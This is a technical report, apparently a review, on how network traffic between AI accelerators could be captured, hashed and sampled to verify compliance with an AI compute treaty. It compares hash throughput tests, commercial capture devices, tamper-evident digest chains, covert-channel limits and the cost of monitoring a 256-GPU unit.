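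Amodo Design first measured hashing alone, using data already in memory. With all 64 threads running (two per core), the fastest 128-bit version of SipHash exceeded 400 Gb/s at every input size from 64 bytes to 32 MiB. AES-GMAC also reached 400 Gb/s with 64-byte inputs. BLAKE3, which is designed for large inputs, needed inputs of about 4 KiB or more to reach that rate.

The next tests used live frames. At first, the same server generated and received the traffic through a loop of cable. The generator used 16 cores but produced only about 35 Gb/s of 64-byte frames, so Amodo Design moved it to a second server. The table shows how many threads each hash then needed to keep up with incoming traffic.

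| Frame size | Traffic reaching the card | AES-GMAC | SipHash | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | Far below 400 Gb/s | Did not keep up | Did not keep up | Did not keep up |
| 512 bytes | Much closer to 400 Gb/s | Did not keep up | Did not keep up | Did not keep up |
| 1,500 bytes | Close to 400 Gb/s | Up to 63 threads | 48 threads | Did not keep up |
| 4,096 bytes | Close to 400 Gb/s | 16 threads | 32 threads | Did not keep up |
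| 9,000 bytes | Essentially 400 Gb/s | Kept up | Kept up | Kept up |

The 4,096-byte result is the most relevant to training, because a full RoCEv2 frame is only slightly larger. At that size, AES-GMAC needed half the server's cores. At 1,500 bytes, even SipHash needed more threads than the server has cores, which leaves little capacity for other work. Amodo Design suggests that 64 physical cores might be enough for 512-byte frames.

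The generator could not fill the link with 64-byte frames, and the server could not hash all the frames that arrived. Hashing alone had been fast enough at this frame size, so the bottleneck was receiving each frame and starting a new hash.

The card's own limit would have prevented a full-rate test even with a better generator. GL Communications' *Duplex 400G Wirespeed Packet Capture and Extraction Solution for High-Speed Networks* describes a recorder that uses the same model of card. It cites NVIDIA for the card's maximum of 246 million 64-byte frames a second, which is 41% of line rate. If a prover filled the link with minimum-size frames, this card would lose more than half of them before any software could hash them.

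BLAKE3 reached line rate only with 9,000-byte frames, and RoCEv2 frames are less than half that size, so the server could hash typical training traffic at line rate only with functions that depend on a secret key. A verifier who wanted an unkeyed hash would need a faster processor or dedicated circuits.

Hashing only the payload took hardly any more time than hashing the whole frame, even for 64-byte frames, where finding and skipping the headers should add the most overhead. The digests can therefore leave out headers that the prover will not have kept, which makes the verifier's job easier.

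### What the tests leave open

To judge whether a hash kept up, Amodo Design compared its throughput with a baseline from a separate run. If the two match on a graph, the server was probably not losing several per cent of the frames. But a loss of one frame in 100,000 would not be visible on the graph, and would make 91% of digests wrong if each covered a 1 GB tensor. Showing that loss is low enough for such digests would require exact counts of frames sent and frames hashed.

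The generator sent frames of one size at a steady rate from many addresses. Real training traffic has pauses, which would help the server, but it also has few connections, which would load the server's cores unevenly. The tests don't show which effect would matter more.

The tests also covered only one direction of a link, and Amodo Design reports no long runs. A server that keeps up for a minute might still lose frames when its drives fill, its processor overheats or another program interrupts it. The card can timestamp frames in hardware, in steps of 2 nanoseconds according to GL Communications, but Amodo Design does not report checking those timestamps against a reference clock.

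### Why the BlueField-3 could not do the work itself

A network card that computed its own digests would depend much less on the server. Amodo Design ran the same hashing software on BlueField-3's 16 Arm processor cores, but no hash function reached 400 Gb/s. Amodo Design suggests that a card with 32 to 64 cores might be fast enough.

The card also has a hardware engine for AES-GCM, an encryption method that produces a short authentication tag along with the encrypted data. Amodo Design passed each frame to the engine as data to authenticate but not encrypt, and used the tag as the digest. This path levelled off at about 162 Gb/s because every frame had to cross the card's memory twice.

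NVIDIA advertises 400 Gb/s for the same kind of encryption, but only for packets that the card processes as they pass through. In that mode, the card reports to software whether a packet's tag was valid but does not pass on the tag itself. Fetching the tag would require copying the whole packet to memory, which brings back the bottleneck. The calculation also includes a packet sequence number, so two packets with identical contents would produce different digests. Amodo Design concluded that neither the cores nor the engine was workable and plans to try an FPGA next.

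### Could one FPGA hash 400 Gb/s?

Cankaya has estimated how much of an FPGA would be needed to hash traffic at 400 Gb/s. He starts from a circuit that computes SHA-3, a standard cryptographic hash that uses no key, at about 34 Gb/s on an older Virtex-7 chip. The circuit uses about 5,500 look-up tables, the small units from which an FPGA builds its logic. Twelve copies would handle about 410 Gb/s and use 66,000 look-up tables, or 13% of those on the mid-range Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P.

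This is a calculation, and he does not report building the twelve-core design. Together, the cores would be only about 1% faster than needed to keep up with a full 400 Gb/s link of RoCEv2 frames. SHA-3 with a 256-bit digest processes data in 136-byte blocks and pads the last one, so a 4,096-byte payload fills 31 blocks, or 4,216 bytes. The whole frame occupies 4,180 bytes on the link, so the cores would have to process 403 Gb/s.

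Twelve cores would not be enough for small frames. A 64-byte frame takes up a whole block, so at line rate the cores would have to process 648 Gb/s. If the device hashes entire frames, the worst size is 136 bytes, because the frame exactly fills one block and needs a second for padding. This raises the load to 697 Gb/s.

| Traffic at 400 Gb/s | Load on the SHA-3 cores | Cores needed | Share of the KU15P's logic |
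|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096-byte payloads, one direction | 403 Gb/s | 12 | 13% |
| 64-byte frames, one direction | 648 Gb/s | 20 | 21% |
| 136-byte frames, one direction | 697 Gb/s | 21 | 22% |
| 136-byte frames, both directions | 1,395 Gb/s | 42 | 44% |

Even the worst case would fit on the chip, so Cankaya's conclusion that hashing needs only modest hardware still holds after the correction. He allows another 5 to 10% of the logic for parsing. But the other parts of a capture device also take up space, and in FETA's 400 Gb/s probe they took up more than packet processing did.

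The speed of the cores is also uncertain. The newer chip should be faster than the Virtex-7, but a design with many copies of a circuit often runs more slowly than a single copy because the wiring between them is longer. Each block's result feeds into the next, so the device can't split a frame among several cores and has to give each core whole frames. A prototype would show how fast the cores run and whether the device can distribute frames among them without losing any.

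### What commercial capture devices are rated for

A product's name can suggest a higher capture rate than the product supports. According to Napatech's *NT400D11 PCIe4 SmartNIC with Link-Capture™ Software*, the NT400D11 has two 100 Gb/s ports and captures 200 Gb/s in total. When Napatech launched the NT400 series as the industry's first 400 Gb/s SmartNIC, it stated that the connection to the host carried only 2 × 100 Gb/s. The 400 Gb/s figure referred to traffic that the card processes and forwards without sending it to the host.

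Cankaya says Napatech's cards can capture up to 2×200 Gb/s without loss. That figure fits a different model, the NT400D13, and only for short periods. Napatech's *NT400D13 PCIe4 SmartNIC with Link-Capture™ Software* lists two 200 Gb/s ports but a sustained capture rate of 220 Gb/s. The card can take in the full 400 Gb/s for 450 milliseconds, using its own memory to store data the host can't yet accept.

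That would be more than enough for honest training traffic on a 200 Gb/s link. The 1.97 GB all-reduce from the worked example would fill both directions for about 79 milliseconds, and the card would have almost three seconds to empty its buffer before the next one. But if a prover filled both directions for longer than 450 milliseconds, the card would lose about 45% of the traffic from then on.

GL Communications makes the most ambitious claim. It says its rack-mounted recorder can write 2×400 Gb/s to disk without loss, which would cover both directions of one 400 Gb/s link. The recorder has two BlueField-3 cards, two 96-core processors and up to 20 solid-state drives, which makes the claim plausible. If each drive writes 7 to 10 GB/s, 20 of them could write 140 to 200 GB/s, and the recorder needs 100 GB/s.

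The company describes tests lasting many hours at the highest frame rates the hardware supports, and acknowledges limits with very small frames. If the card's frame rate were the only constraint, the card would reach line rate with frames of about 183 bytes or more. One test setup loads each port less than the headline implies, because it spreads 800 Gb/s of generated traffic over four 400 Gb/s links, an average of 200 Gb/s per link.

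GL Communications' *Continuous 400 Gbps Packet Recording and Intelligent Traffic Analysis* (2026) advertises continuous recording for weeks to months. The recorder holds up to 240 TB and then overwrites its oldest data, so at the full 800 Gb/s it would retain only the last 40 minutes. It would hold about two days of the worked example's traffic, which averages 58 TB a day in each direction.

GL Communications writes that its portable recorders do not capture 400 Gb/s traffic at wire speed, but its specification tables for the same machines list wire-speed capture on a single 400 Gb/s port. A buyer should therefore test a recorder before relying on its specification.

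Most specialist vendors advertise lower rates. FMADIO's *100% Packet Capture* claims 200 Gb/s to disk at up to 297 million frames a second, which is full line rate even for the smallest frames. It mentions 400 Gb/s links but gives no capture rate for them. FMADIO's 5414, a model with detailed specifications, sustains 100 Gb/s and accepts short bursts at 200 Gb/s using 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory.

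Endace sells one model that records at up to 100 Gb/s and another that stores up to three petabytes but sustains only 60 Gb/s. Endace says customers can combine several units to record faster traffic. Some newer 400 Gb/s cards are not aimed at capture. Converge Digest's *Napatech Debuts 400G DPU with Altera FPGA* describes the F3070X as a product for moving and compressing data, among other tasks, and gives no capture rate or timestamp figures.

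Research systems have reached 400 Gb/s, but with narrower goals. Lai and colleagues used servers that could send up to 400 Gb/s to their switch and FPGA, which processed only headers. They replayed recorded internet traffic mixed with an old denial-of-service attack and checked how accurately the system estimated the concentration of traffic on particular addresses. The radio astronomers Liu, Burnett and colleagues came close to 400 Gb/s with an ordinary card, but only for large packets that needed little processing. In *Complete FPGA-based SmartNIC solution*, DYNANIC claims, based on its own measurements, to deliver the full 400 Gb/s from an FPGA card to host memory.

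The table lists what each device is rated for or has achieved. Rates are totals across all ports.

| Device | Ports | Capture rate | Timestamp resolution; accuracy | Buffer | Host bus | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GL Communications rack-mounted recorder | 4 × 400G | 800 Gb/s to disk, less for very small frames | 2 ns; ±10 ns | 768 GB host memory | PCIe 5.0, two cards | Vendor's own tests |
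| Amodo Design server | 1 × 400G used | About 400 Gb/s hashed, large frames only | Not tested | 128 GB host memory | PCIe 5.0 | Engineering firm's published tests |
| DYNANIC on an XpressSX card | 400G | 400 Gb/s to host memory | Not stated | Not stated | PCIe 5.0 | Vendor's own tests |
| Lai and colleagues | 400G | Headers only, from traffic of up to 400 Gb/s | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Preliminary research paper |
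| Napatech NT400D13 | 2 × 200G | 220 Gb/s; 400 Gb/s for 450 ms | 1 ns; not stated | 16 GB | PCIe 4.0 | Data sheet |
| Napatech NT400D11 | 2 × 100G | 200 Gb/s | 1 ns; not stated | 12 GB | PCIe 4.0 | Data sheet |
| FMADIO 200 Gb/s recorder | Not stated | 200 Gb/s to disk | Not stated; ±10 ns | Not stated | Not stated | Vendor's website |
| Cisco Nexus timestamp card | 2 × 10G | 10 Gb/s per port | 0.25 ns; clock within 1 to 2 ns | Not stated | PCIe 3.0 | Data sheet |

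The slowest card in the table, from Cisco, has the finest timestamps. Cisco states that the card's clock stays within 1 nanosecond of a pulse from a reference clock, or within 2 nanoseconds using PTP. These figures are weak evidence of how precise timestamps would be on a 400 Gb/s link, which has a more complex receiver. Napatech gives a timestamp resolution of 1 nanosecond for its whole range of capture cards but doesn't state their accuracy.

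GL Communications and FMADIO both claim accuracy of ±10 nanoseconds, so two recorders could disagree by up to 20 nanoseconds. Matching frames by time alone allows a disagreement of up to 40 nanoseconds. But the claimed figures describe how closely the clock follows global time, and the receiver may add its own error. If that error is up to 10 nanoseconds, as it might be in a simple 400 Gb/s design, two recorders could disagree by the full 40 nanoseconds. Any device in the table with a stated timestamp resolution would be precise enough to recognise training steps or ring steps.

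Independent tests provide stronger evidence, but at lower speeds. cPacket paid the test company Tolly to test its 220 TB recorder, which it advertises as capable of 200 Gb/s. Tolly's *cPacket cStor® 200S Packet Capture & Analytics Observability* reports no loss on one or two 100 Gb/s links, even while users searched and downloaded the recorded traffic. The test used frames of mixed sizes, averaging about 350 bytes judging by the reported throughput, so it does not show whether the recorder can capture a full link of minimum-size frames without loss.

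### Does existing equipment handle 800 Gb/s?

In his summary, Cankaya writes that FPGA-based taps used in trading networks can parse and timestamp traffic at 800 Gb/s and higher, which would be faster than these products. Later in the same note, he says deployed systems run at 10 to 400 Gb/s, and none of his commercial examples reaches 800 Gb/s.

His examples include a 100 Gb/s tap from LDA and Napatech's 2×200 Gb/s cards. He gives no speed for the Arista 7130, his main example from stock trading. The fastest is a family of NEOX Networks taps, with models up to 400 Gb/s. But tapping a link is much easier than recording it. NEOX Networks' own recorder writes to disk at a sustained rate of only 100 Gb/s, according to the company's *PacketGrizzly Packet Capture Appliance*.

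The parsing part of the claim has better support. Cankaya cites one FPGA parser that reached 686 Gb/s in 2011 and another that exceeded 1 Tb/s in 2018, so reading headers need not be the bottleneck at 800 Gb/s. Neither result shows that a device can receive the optical signal, timestamp every frame and deliver the data without loss.

Teledyne LeCroy's M1288, a laboratory instrument for debugging network equipment, comes closest to capture on an 800 Gb/s link. Teledyne LeCroy advertises complete capture in both directions at that speed on the front page of *SierraNet™ M1288 Ethernet and Fibre Channel Protocol Test System* (2024), but a footnote says that capture may fall below line rate in some configurations. When that happens, the instrument reports how many frames it missed, which a verifier would also want.

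According to Teledyne LeCroy's *SierraNet M1288 Analyzer*, capture at 800 Gb/s requires two units. Each has 128 GB of memory, so together they would fill in about 1.3 seconds if the link were busy in both directions. That is long enough to record an all-reduce but shorter than many training steps. The instrument could help test an 800 Gb/s capture device but could not serve as a permanent recorder.

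GL Communications also uses the label 800G, but for the combined rate of ports that each run at 400 Gb/s. To use such a recorder on an 800 Gb/s link, the verifier could put a switch on the monitor leg to divide the frames among several slower ports. The switch would have to timestamp and number the frames before dividing them, and it would need buffers large enough for any port that received more than its share.

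### Stock exchanges as a precedent

Trading networks are a useful precedent for lossless capture, though they don't establish whether it works at 400 Gb/s. Exchanges and trading firms need to know exactly when each order arrived, and a missing frame could be the one in dispute. Cankaya reports that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has disclosed using dozens of Arista's FPGA devices to capture the traffic of firms whose servers sit in its data centre.

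STAC's *DRW Technologies NetRaptor Packet Capture Appliance* describes tests of a traffic recorder that used stock-exchange data and were designed with some input from a major bank. The recorder captured a full 10 Gb/s on one port without loss. It sustained a total of 1 Gb/s while answering up to 48 queries at once, and accepted bursts of more than 1 GB on each of several ports.

A single GPU link in the worked example averages 5.3 Gb/s in each direction, or about ten times the earlier sustained total with both directions combined. The bursts are also much faster. A gigabyte takes 20 milliseconds to arrive at 400 Gb/s, compared with 800 milliseconds at 10 Gb/s.

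Trading and training links differ less in frame rate than in data rate. A 10 Gb/s link full of minimum-size frames carries 14.9 million frames a second, while a 400 Gb/s link full of large RoCEv2 frames carries about 12 million. Experience with timestamping and numbering small trading messages should therefore carry over to ordinary training traffic. Moving 40 times as much data is harder, and if the 400 Gb/s link were full of minimum-size frames, the capture device would also have to handle 40 times as many frames.

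Trading also needs much more precise timing than verification does. Two firms may send competing orders nanoseconds apart, and their sequence can decide who gets the trade, whereas a verifier looking for training steps can tolerate errors of milliseconds. Recorders on both trading and training networks have to cope with synchronised bursts, though, since market news can make many firms send orders at once.

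Cankaya argues that the precedent extends to adversarial conditions, because traders may try to hide misconduct and regulators need complete records. The comparison holds only in part. The European clock rules govern the timestamps on a firm's records and do not themselves require a copy of every frame. An exchange also runs the network it records and can compare a capture with the orders its trading system received. A trading firm could try to overload the recorder only through a connection whose speed the exchange had chosen. Under an AI treaty, by contrast, the prover would control both ends of the link and every switch in between.

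## How can two parties who distrust each other rely on the same capture record?

The verifier's capture device sits in the prover's building, so the verifier fears that the prover will tamper with the device or its records, leaving frames missing, altered or wrongly timed. The device also receives some of the prover's most valuable data, and the prover fears that it will leak model weights, training data or customers' messages.

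A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites an attack that changes only the chemical doping of a chip's transistors, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design therefore requires each side to trust only its own processors.

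He also assumes that being caught would be unacceptable to either side. Random checks can then be a strong deterrent, because a single detection is enough to expose a cheater.

### Commit first, show later

The verifier receives only digests, each covering one frame or a group of frames, and the prover keeps the contents. When the verifier challenges a digest, the prover sends the data it covers to isolated computers inside the prover's facility. These computers check the data against the digest and report only the result. If the data is missing or doesn't match, the prover fails the challenge.

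A loose pile of digests would not show whether someone had removed or reordered some of them. The device can prevent this by chaining them. If *d*ₖ is the digest of group *k* and *t*ₖ is its timestamp, the device computes

*c*ₖ = hash(*c*ₖ₋₁, *k*, *t*ₖ, *d*ₖ)

Changing an entry changes every later value of *c*, so the device's signature on the latest value covers the whole record up to that point. A hash tree, which combines digests in pairs until one root is left, has the same effect and makes single entries quicker to check. With a billion entries, about 30 digests are enough to link one entry to the signed root. Cankaya suggests signed roots as a defence against a prover who drops digests before they reach the verifier.

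Larger groups of frames mean fewer digests but more data to reproduce for each challenge. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each digest covers 150 frames, and two chatbot answers take up 120 and 70 frames. The first digest covers all of the first answer and 30 frames of the second, so the prover needs an index showing which data belongs to which digest.

Grouping frames also protects the prover by making their contents harder to guess. Nobody can recover the data directly from a digest, but the verifier could hash likely contents and look for a match. If a frame held a single token in a standard template, the verifier would have only about 200,000 possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one very fast chip could guess any meaningful text of fewer than seven tokens within a month, and recommend at least ten tokens per message or larger groups of frames. Gradients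 have far too many possible values to guess, but the verifier might recognise a public model's weights if it knew where each group began.

### Letting the prover watch the output

Cankaya and colleagues propose that the verifier control the hashing device and the prover watch everything the device sends. The digests leave on a dedicated fibre, where a passive splitter gives the prover a copy. The prover recomputes the digests from its own copy of the traffic and compares the two sets. The splitter can be as simple as two fused strands of glass, which both sides can inspect.

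A dishonest device could still send correct digests and hide a message in their timing or in small changes to the light. The prover therefore adds a re-timer, which converts the light to an electrical signal and resends the digests with its own laser, on its own schedule. Since the re-timer could alter the digests, a second splitter lets the verifier's equipment check its output. This arrangement works without any processor that both sides must trust.

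The device could also leak data one bit at a time through deliberate errors, so the two sides must agree how many errors they will tolerate before investigating. The verifier still has to trust its own device inside the prover's building, which requires physical security. Cankaya and colleagues have tested the design only in a software simulation that ran at about 39 Mb/s, roughly a ten-thousandth of 400 Gb/s.

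The last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden data, so Cankaya leaves timestamps out of the device's output and has both sides record when each digest arrives. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, he writes that he does not expect verification to need nanosecond or microsecond precision. If the re-timer released digests every 10 milliseconds, their arrival times would be precise enough to identify training steps but not the 313-microsecond ring steps.

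For finer timing, the device has to send its own timestamps. Suppose these have 1-nanosecond steps, but the prover's check would accept any of ten values. Each timestamp could then hide about 3.3 bits. At 12 million frames a second, this comes to 40 Mb/s, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The device could instead send one timestamp for each 512 KiB of data, rounded to the nearest 10 microseconds. If the prover can check the time to within 100 nanoseconds, the device can choose between two values only when the true time is close to a rounding boundary, which happens about 2% of the time. This cuts the possible leak on a full link to about 2 kb/s. The rounding error is at most 5 microseconds, which is small enough to follow ring steps.

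### How long must a digest be?

Amodo Design rules out 64-bit digests because different frames would soon share one by accident, and sets 128 bits as the minimum. But the prover could also create a match deliberately. It could prepare an innocent frame and a forbidden one, and vary a few unimportant bytes in each until it found a pair with the same digest. It could then send the forbidden frame and produce the innocent one when challenged.

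The formula for accidental matches also gives the expected number of attempts. The table assumes a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, a speed that Cankaya and colleagues take from Bitcoin mining as an upper bound.

| Digest length | First accidental match, one direction of a 400 Gb/s link | Time to create a match deliberately | Digests for a full link of RoCEv2 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
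| 64 bits | 9 seconds | Less than a millisecond | 0.10 GB/s |
| 128 bits | 1,200 years | 32 hours | 0.19 GB/s |
| 256 bits | More than 10²² years | More than 10¹⁶ years | 0.38 GB/s |

Cankaya and colleagues expect a real attack on longer inputs to be 10 to 100 times slower. At that speed, attacking a 128-bit hash would still take only two weeks to a few months. A hash that anyone can compute should therefore be 256 bits long, the length they use in their storage estimates.

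Making a checksum longer doesn't stop someone from altering the data and keeping the same checksum. Amodo Design changed a payment from 1000 to 9000 in a short message and restored the original CRC32 checksum by changing six padding characters. Ethernet's frame checksum is also a 32-bit CRC, so it can't serve as a digest.

With a keyed hash, the prover could not compute digests to search for matching pairs, so 128 bits could be enough. In Amodo Design's server tests, only keyed functions also kept up with RoCEv2-sized frames. But with a keyed hash, both sides depend on whoever holds the key.

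If only the verifier has the key, the prover can't recompute the digests, so it can't tell by watching the output whether they are actually encrypted secrets. At 128 bits per frame and 12 million frames a second, the output could carry 1.5 Gb/s, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in an hour and a half. The verifier could also falsely claim that the prover's data did not match the record. If the prover has the key too, it may be able to construct false data that matches.

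The verifier could commit to a key in advance and reveal it an hour later. But the prover could then use the key to forge data unless it had already committed to its copy of the traffic with an unkeyed hash, so someone would still have to compute an unkeyed hash at line rate.

### Links between accelerators

The full design from Cankaya and colleagues covers only links to the outside world. On those links, an additional device rewrites header fields that could hide messages and buffers live traffic, for 10 milliseconds in one example, to remove signals hidden in its timing. Chatbot users would barely notice this delay, but it would slow training. In the worked example, data makes 126 sequential hops around the ring. Adding 10 milliseconds to each hop would lengthen a 39-millisecond all-reduce by at least 1.26 seconds, more than 40% of a 2.95-second step.

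A tap between accelerators therefore has to be passive, so it can't remove data hidden in headers. In RoCEv2, the sender could hide about 190 Mb/s of data in the 16-bit source port on a full link. At that rate, a 1.97 GB all-reduce would take about 80 seconds, so this would be a poor way to hide large-scale training. The verifier can also keep the headers or include them in the digests.

The method for watching the device's output works here too. The re-timer delays only the digests, so it doesn't slow training. But the prover would need capture equipment as fast as the verifier's to recompute every digest. It could use less equipment by checking links at random, as long as the verifier's device couldn't tell when the prover was checking.

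Producing the contents later is much harder. The 8,192 GPUs in the worked example would send about 470 PB a day, so in less than three days they would exceed the 1,260 PB that Cankaya and colleagues pessimistically estimate for a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 GPUs. Cankaya suggests the taps could store the sampled tensors themselves. He also considers having the prover regenerate the data bit for bit, but calls this more speculative.

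The prover could also keep the contents only until the samples are drawn. A minute of outgoing traffic from one GPU is about 40 GB, which would fit in a server's memory. The prover would first send the digests to the verifier, and the two sides would then draw the samples together. Each side would pick a random number and send the other a digest of that number, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side could steer the choice, and the prover would already have committed to the contents.

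The computers that check a sample also need to know what it is. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the prover to send specially formatted information to the taps during the computation. For example, a label could give the job, training step and layer. If the prover lied in a label, the computers would fail to reproduce the tensor from the declared computation.

The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports no known published design that commits to tensors on the data path. It describes a system that commits to selected tensors during fine-tuning and later recomputes samples, which slows training by 11 to 36%. A passive tap would avoid that slowdown because it does the hashing on separate hardware.

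### How to show that nothing is missing

A signed chain shows that nobody has removed an entry, but not that the device made an entry for every frame. The signed record should therefore include the device's arrival numbers and drop counts. The device should also send an entry at fixed intervals when the link is idle, so that a gap in entries always means something is wrong.

The verifier can compare these counts with those from the prover's switch, which would expose frames that the device's receiver could not read. Both readings have to cover the same period, and on a link full of RoCEv2 frames, reading one counter a millisecond late changes its count by 12,000 frames. It is therefore best to compare totals during a pause in the traffic. The prover could falsify the switch's counters, so this check is better for finding accidental errors than cheating.

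A second capture device on the same link gives independent evidence. If the two devices lose frames independently, the number that both missed is roughly

(frames only A recorded × frames only B recorded) / frames both recorded

For example, if A alone recorded 40 frames of a burst, B alone recorded 30, and both recorded the same 480,000, the estimated number of frames missing from both records is 0.0025, so there are probably none. The estimate is far too low if the same burst overloads both devices. Using different designs with different buffers reduces this risk, and Cankaya recommends building taps from several devices with separate supply chains. If the two devices share a monitor leg, each gets only half of the leg's already weak light.

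The verifier can use regular test frames to check the whole path from the link to the record. The verifier supplies unpredictable contents, the prover sends them over the live link, and the verifier looks for their digests in the record. If 3 million test frames are recorded without a loss, the verifier can be 95% confident that the loss rate during the test was below one in a million. At 1,000 test frames a second, this takes 50 minutes. The verifier should choose when the prover sends the frames and include busy periods, when losses are most likely.

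### Traffic the device cannot keep up with

The surest defence against deliberate overload is a device that can handle a link full of minimum-size frames indefinitely. Such a link carries about 50 times as many frames per second as full-speed training traffic.

If that is too expensive, the agreement can make overload a reportable event. For example, it could set a limit of 50 million frames a second, which ordinary training would not need to exceed. Cankaya proposes a similar rule for storage links.

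A line-rate counter in front of its buffers lets the device add the start, end and size of each overload to the signed record, even if it has lost the packets' contents. The prover sees these entries in its copy of the output and can use its own counts to dispute a false one.

The rule also has to say how much overload is acceptable. Allowing one second of overload a day would leave up to 50 GB unrecorded in each direction of a link, enough for about 25 of the roughly 29,000 all-reduces in a full day of the example's training. But if 20 links were overloaded during the same second, the prover could move a one-terabyte model across the site unrecorded. The agreement therefore needs a limit for the whole site as well as for each link.

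Some overloads and mismatches will be accidents. Cankaya warns that if the verifier excused every fault, a prover could pass off cheating as malfunction, but if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, an agreement would quickly collapse. He calls for tests before deployment to learn which faults are normal, and for an agreed procedure in which the prover discloses more at each stage of an investigation. The record can help identify the cause of a fault, because weak light and overload leave different patterns of loss. If the prover says a legitimate job caused the overload, inspectors can ask to see the job rerun.

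## How many capture devices would a cluster need, and is full capture necessary?

Capturing all the traffic between one 256-GPU unit and its neighbours would take 512 receivers and add about 23% to the unit's price. Sampling the same links could add 1% or less. If the verifier only wants to know whether GPUs that should be serving customers have joined a large training run, byte counts may be enough. Limiting bandwidth could also make such a run impractical, with no need to record traffic.

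### Capturing every link

Amodo Design puts one hashing device behind a tap on one link, and full capture would need a tap and a device for every link. Cankaya bases his estimates on a 256-GPU unit. The switches that connect this unit to others have 512 ports in total. Half of them connect to the unit's own GPUs, which leaves 256 links to tap, with a total capacity of 204.8 Tb/s.

A tap on each link has two monitor outputs, so full capture needs 512 receivers, and 512 FPGAs if each handles 400 Gb/s. Cankaya budgets $5,000 for an FPGA and $450 for an optical transceiver. At those prices the parts would cost $2.8 million, or 23% of the $12 million he estimates for the whole unit. If one FPGA could handle both directions of a link, the share would fall to 13%. His target is less than 5%, and ideally less than 1%. With servers like the one Amodo Design tested, the verifier would need 512 capture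 servers to monitor 32 GPU servers.

Cankaya rules out full capture mainly because of the storage it would need. That is a good reason not to keep the contents, but digests are much smaller. If every link carried the traffic of the worked example, 32-byte digests for the unit would take up about 230 TB a day at one per frame, or 1.8 TB at one per 512 KiB. The receivers and FPGAs would cost the same either way.

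Faster links will make full capture even harder. Cisco (2025) quotes a forecast by the market research firm Dell'Oro that most switch ports in AI back-end networks would run at 800 Gb/s in 2025 and 1.6 Tb/s in 2027. At 1.6 Tb/s, the same 256 links would have a capacity of 819 Tb/s.

### Reading one link at a time

Cankaya proposes putting splitters on all 256 links but reading only one at a time. An optical switch sends the diverted light from one splitter to a single FPGA and changes links at random. Each splitter diverts the same share of light whether or not it is being read, so the prover can't tell from a live link whether the verifier is reading it. If the verifier tapped only a few links permanently, the prover could send forbidden traffic over the others.

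He puts the optical switch at $10,000 to $15,000 and the whole system at about $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's price. He describes the result as a 0.01% sample, about 20 Gb/s. One link out of 256 is 0.4% of the capacity, about 40 times that sample, so the device must read for only about 1.5 seconds a minute to average 20 Gb/s. While it is reading, the link's two directions can deliver 800 Gb/s, so the receiver must be as fast as one built for full capture.

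Sampling at this rate could work well for detecting training. If the device watched a random link for three seconds every two minutes, it would sample 720 windows a day, each long enough to contain a complete 2.95-second training step. A hidden job that used only eight of the 256 links would appear in about 22 of those windows.

The $25,000 estimate may be too low, because it covers only one optical switch with 256 inputs. A 400GBASE-DR4 link spreads each frame over four fibres, so capturing both directions would take eight synchronised switches. At Cankaya's price, these would cost $80,000 to $120,000, which is at most 1% of the unit's price. Cankaya lists the spreading of data across several fibres as an open problem. Transceivers that send all four lanes down one fibre at different wavelengths would reduce the number of switches to two.

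The optical switch also absorbs some light, a loss that Cankaya's calculation for the monitor leg omits. If the switch absorbed a fifth of the light, a 10% tap would deliver 80 to 160 microwatts per lane, which on some links is too little for an ordinary photodiode.

His totals for worldwide deployment contain a larger discrepancy. He says he assumes 15 million H100-equivalents (AI chips counted by how many of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs would match their computing power), which would amount to 58,600 units. But he lists 390,600 optical switches at one per unit, which corresponds to 100 million H100-equivalents. He expects the stock to reach that size by 2027, so the larger total may be more useful for planning a treaty. It probably overstates the number of links, though, because a new chip can count as several H100s without having several times as many connections.

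The difference matters because optical switches are scarce. Cankaya cites industry figures of about 10,000 made in 2023 and a forecast of more than 50,000 by 2029. At 50,000 a year, 58,600 switches would take a little over a year to make and 390,600 would take nearly eight years. These times would be eight times as long if each unit needs eight switches. Full capture would instead face a shortage of FPGAs. Even the smaller stock would need 30 million, and Cankaya guesses that annual production of suitable chips is in the low millions.

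### Counting bytes

Network cards and switches already count the bytes they send and receive, so reading their counters costs almost nothing. But these counters belong to the prover, so the verifier needs a receiver on every monitor leg to count independently at the taps. A cheap light meter could not measure the traffic, because an Ethernet transmitter keeps sending filler when it has no frames to send.

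The receivers alone would cost about $230,000 per unit, or 1.9% of the unit's price. The counting itself needs little hardware. IEEE ComSoc's *Broadcom's Open Ethernet Fabric* describes a 102.4 Tb/s switch chip, and two such chips could in principle count the traffic from all 512 monitor legs. An independent byte count on every link could still cost more than sampling frames, because sampling shares one receiver among all the links.

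| Option for one 256-GPU unit | Main equipment | Parts cost | Share of unit's price | What the verifier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture every link | 512 receivers, 256 to 512 FPGAs | $1.5 to $2.8 million | 13 to 23% | A record of every frame |
| Sample links at random | 1 to 8 optical switches, at least 1 FPGA | About $25,000 (Cankaya); over $100,000 with eight switches | 0.2 to about 1% | Complete frames from one link at a time |
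| Count bytes at the taps | 512 receivers, 2 switch chips | $230,000 plus the switches | About 2% or more | Independent totals for every link |
| Count bytes on the prover's servers | Software only | Close to zero | Close to zero | Totals that the prover could falsify |

### A test with four GPUs

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested whether byte counts on the prover's servers could distinguish training from inference. They rented two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, connected by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds, and most of the graphs showed five-minute averages.

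For training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model across both servers. For inference, they ran separate programs that generated text, images and short videos. In one comparison, training traffic between the servers averaged about 1 GB/s, about 100,000 times the text inference average of about 10 kB/s. In another comparison, both training jobs reached 2 to 3 GB/s. Image generation produced the most inference traffic, peaking at about 700 kB/s.

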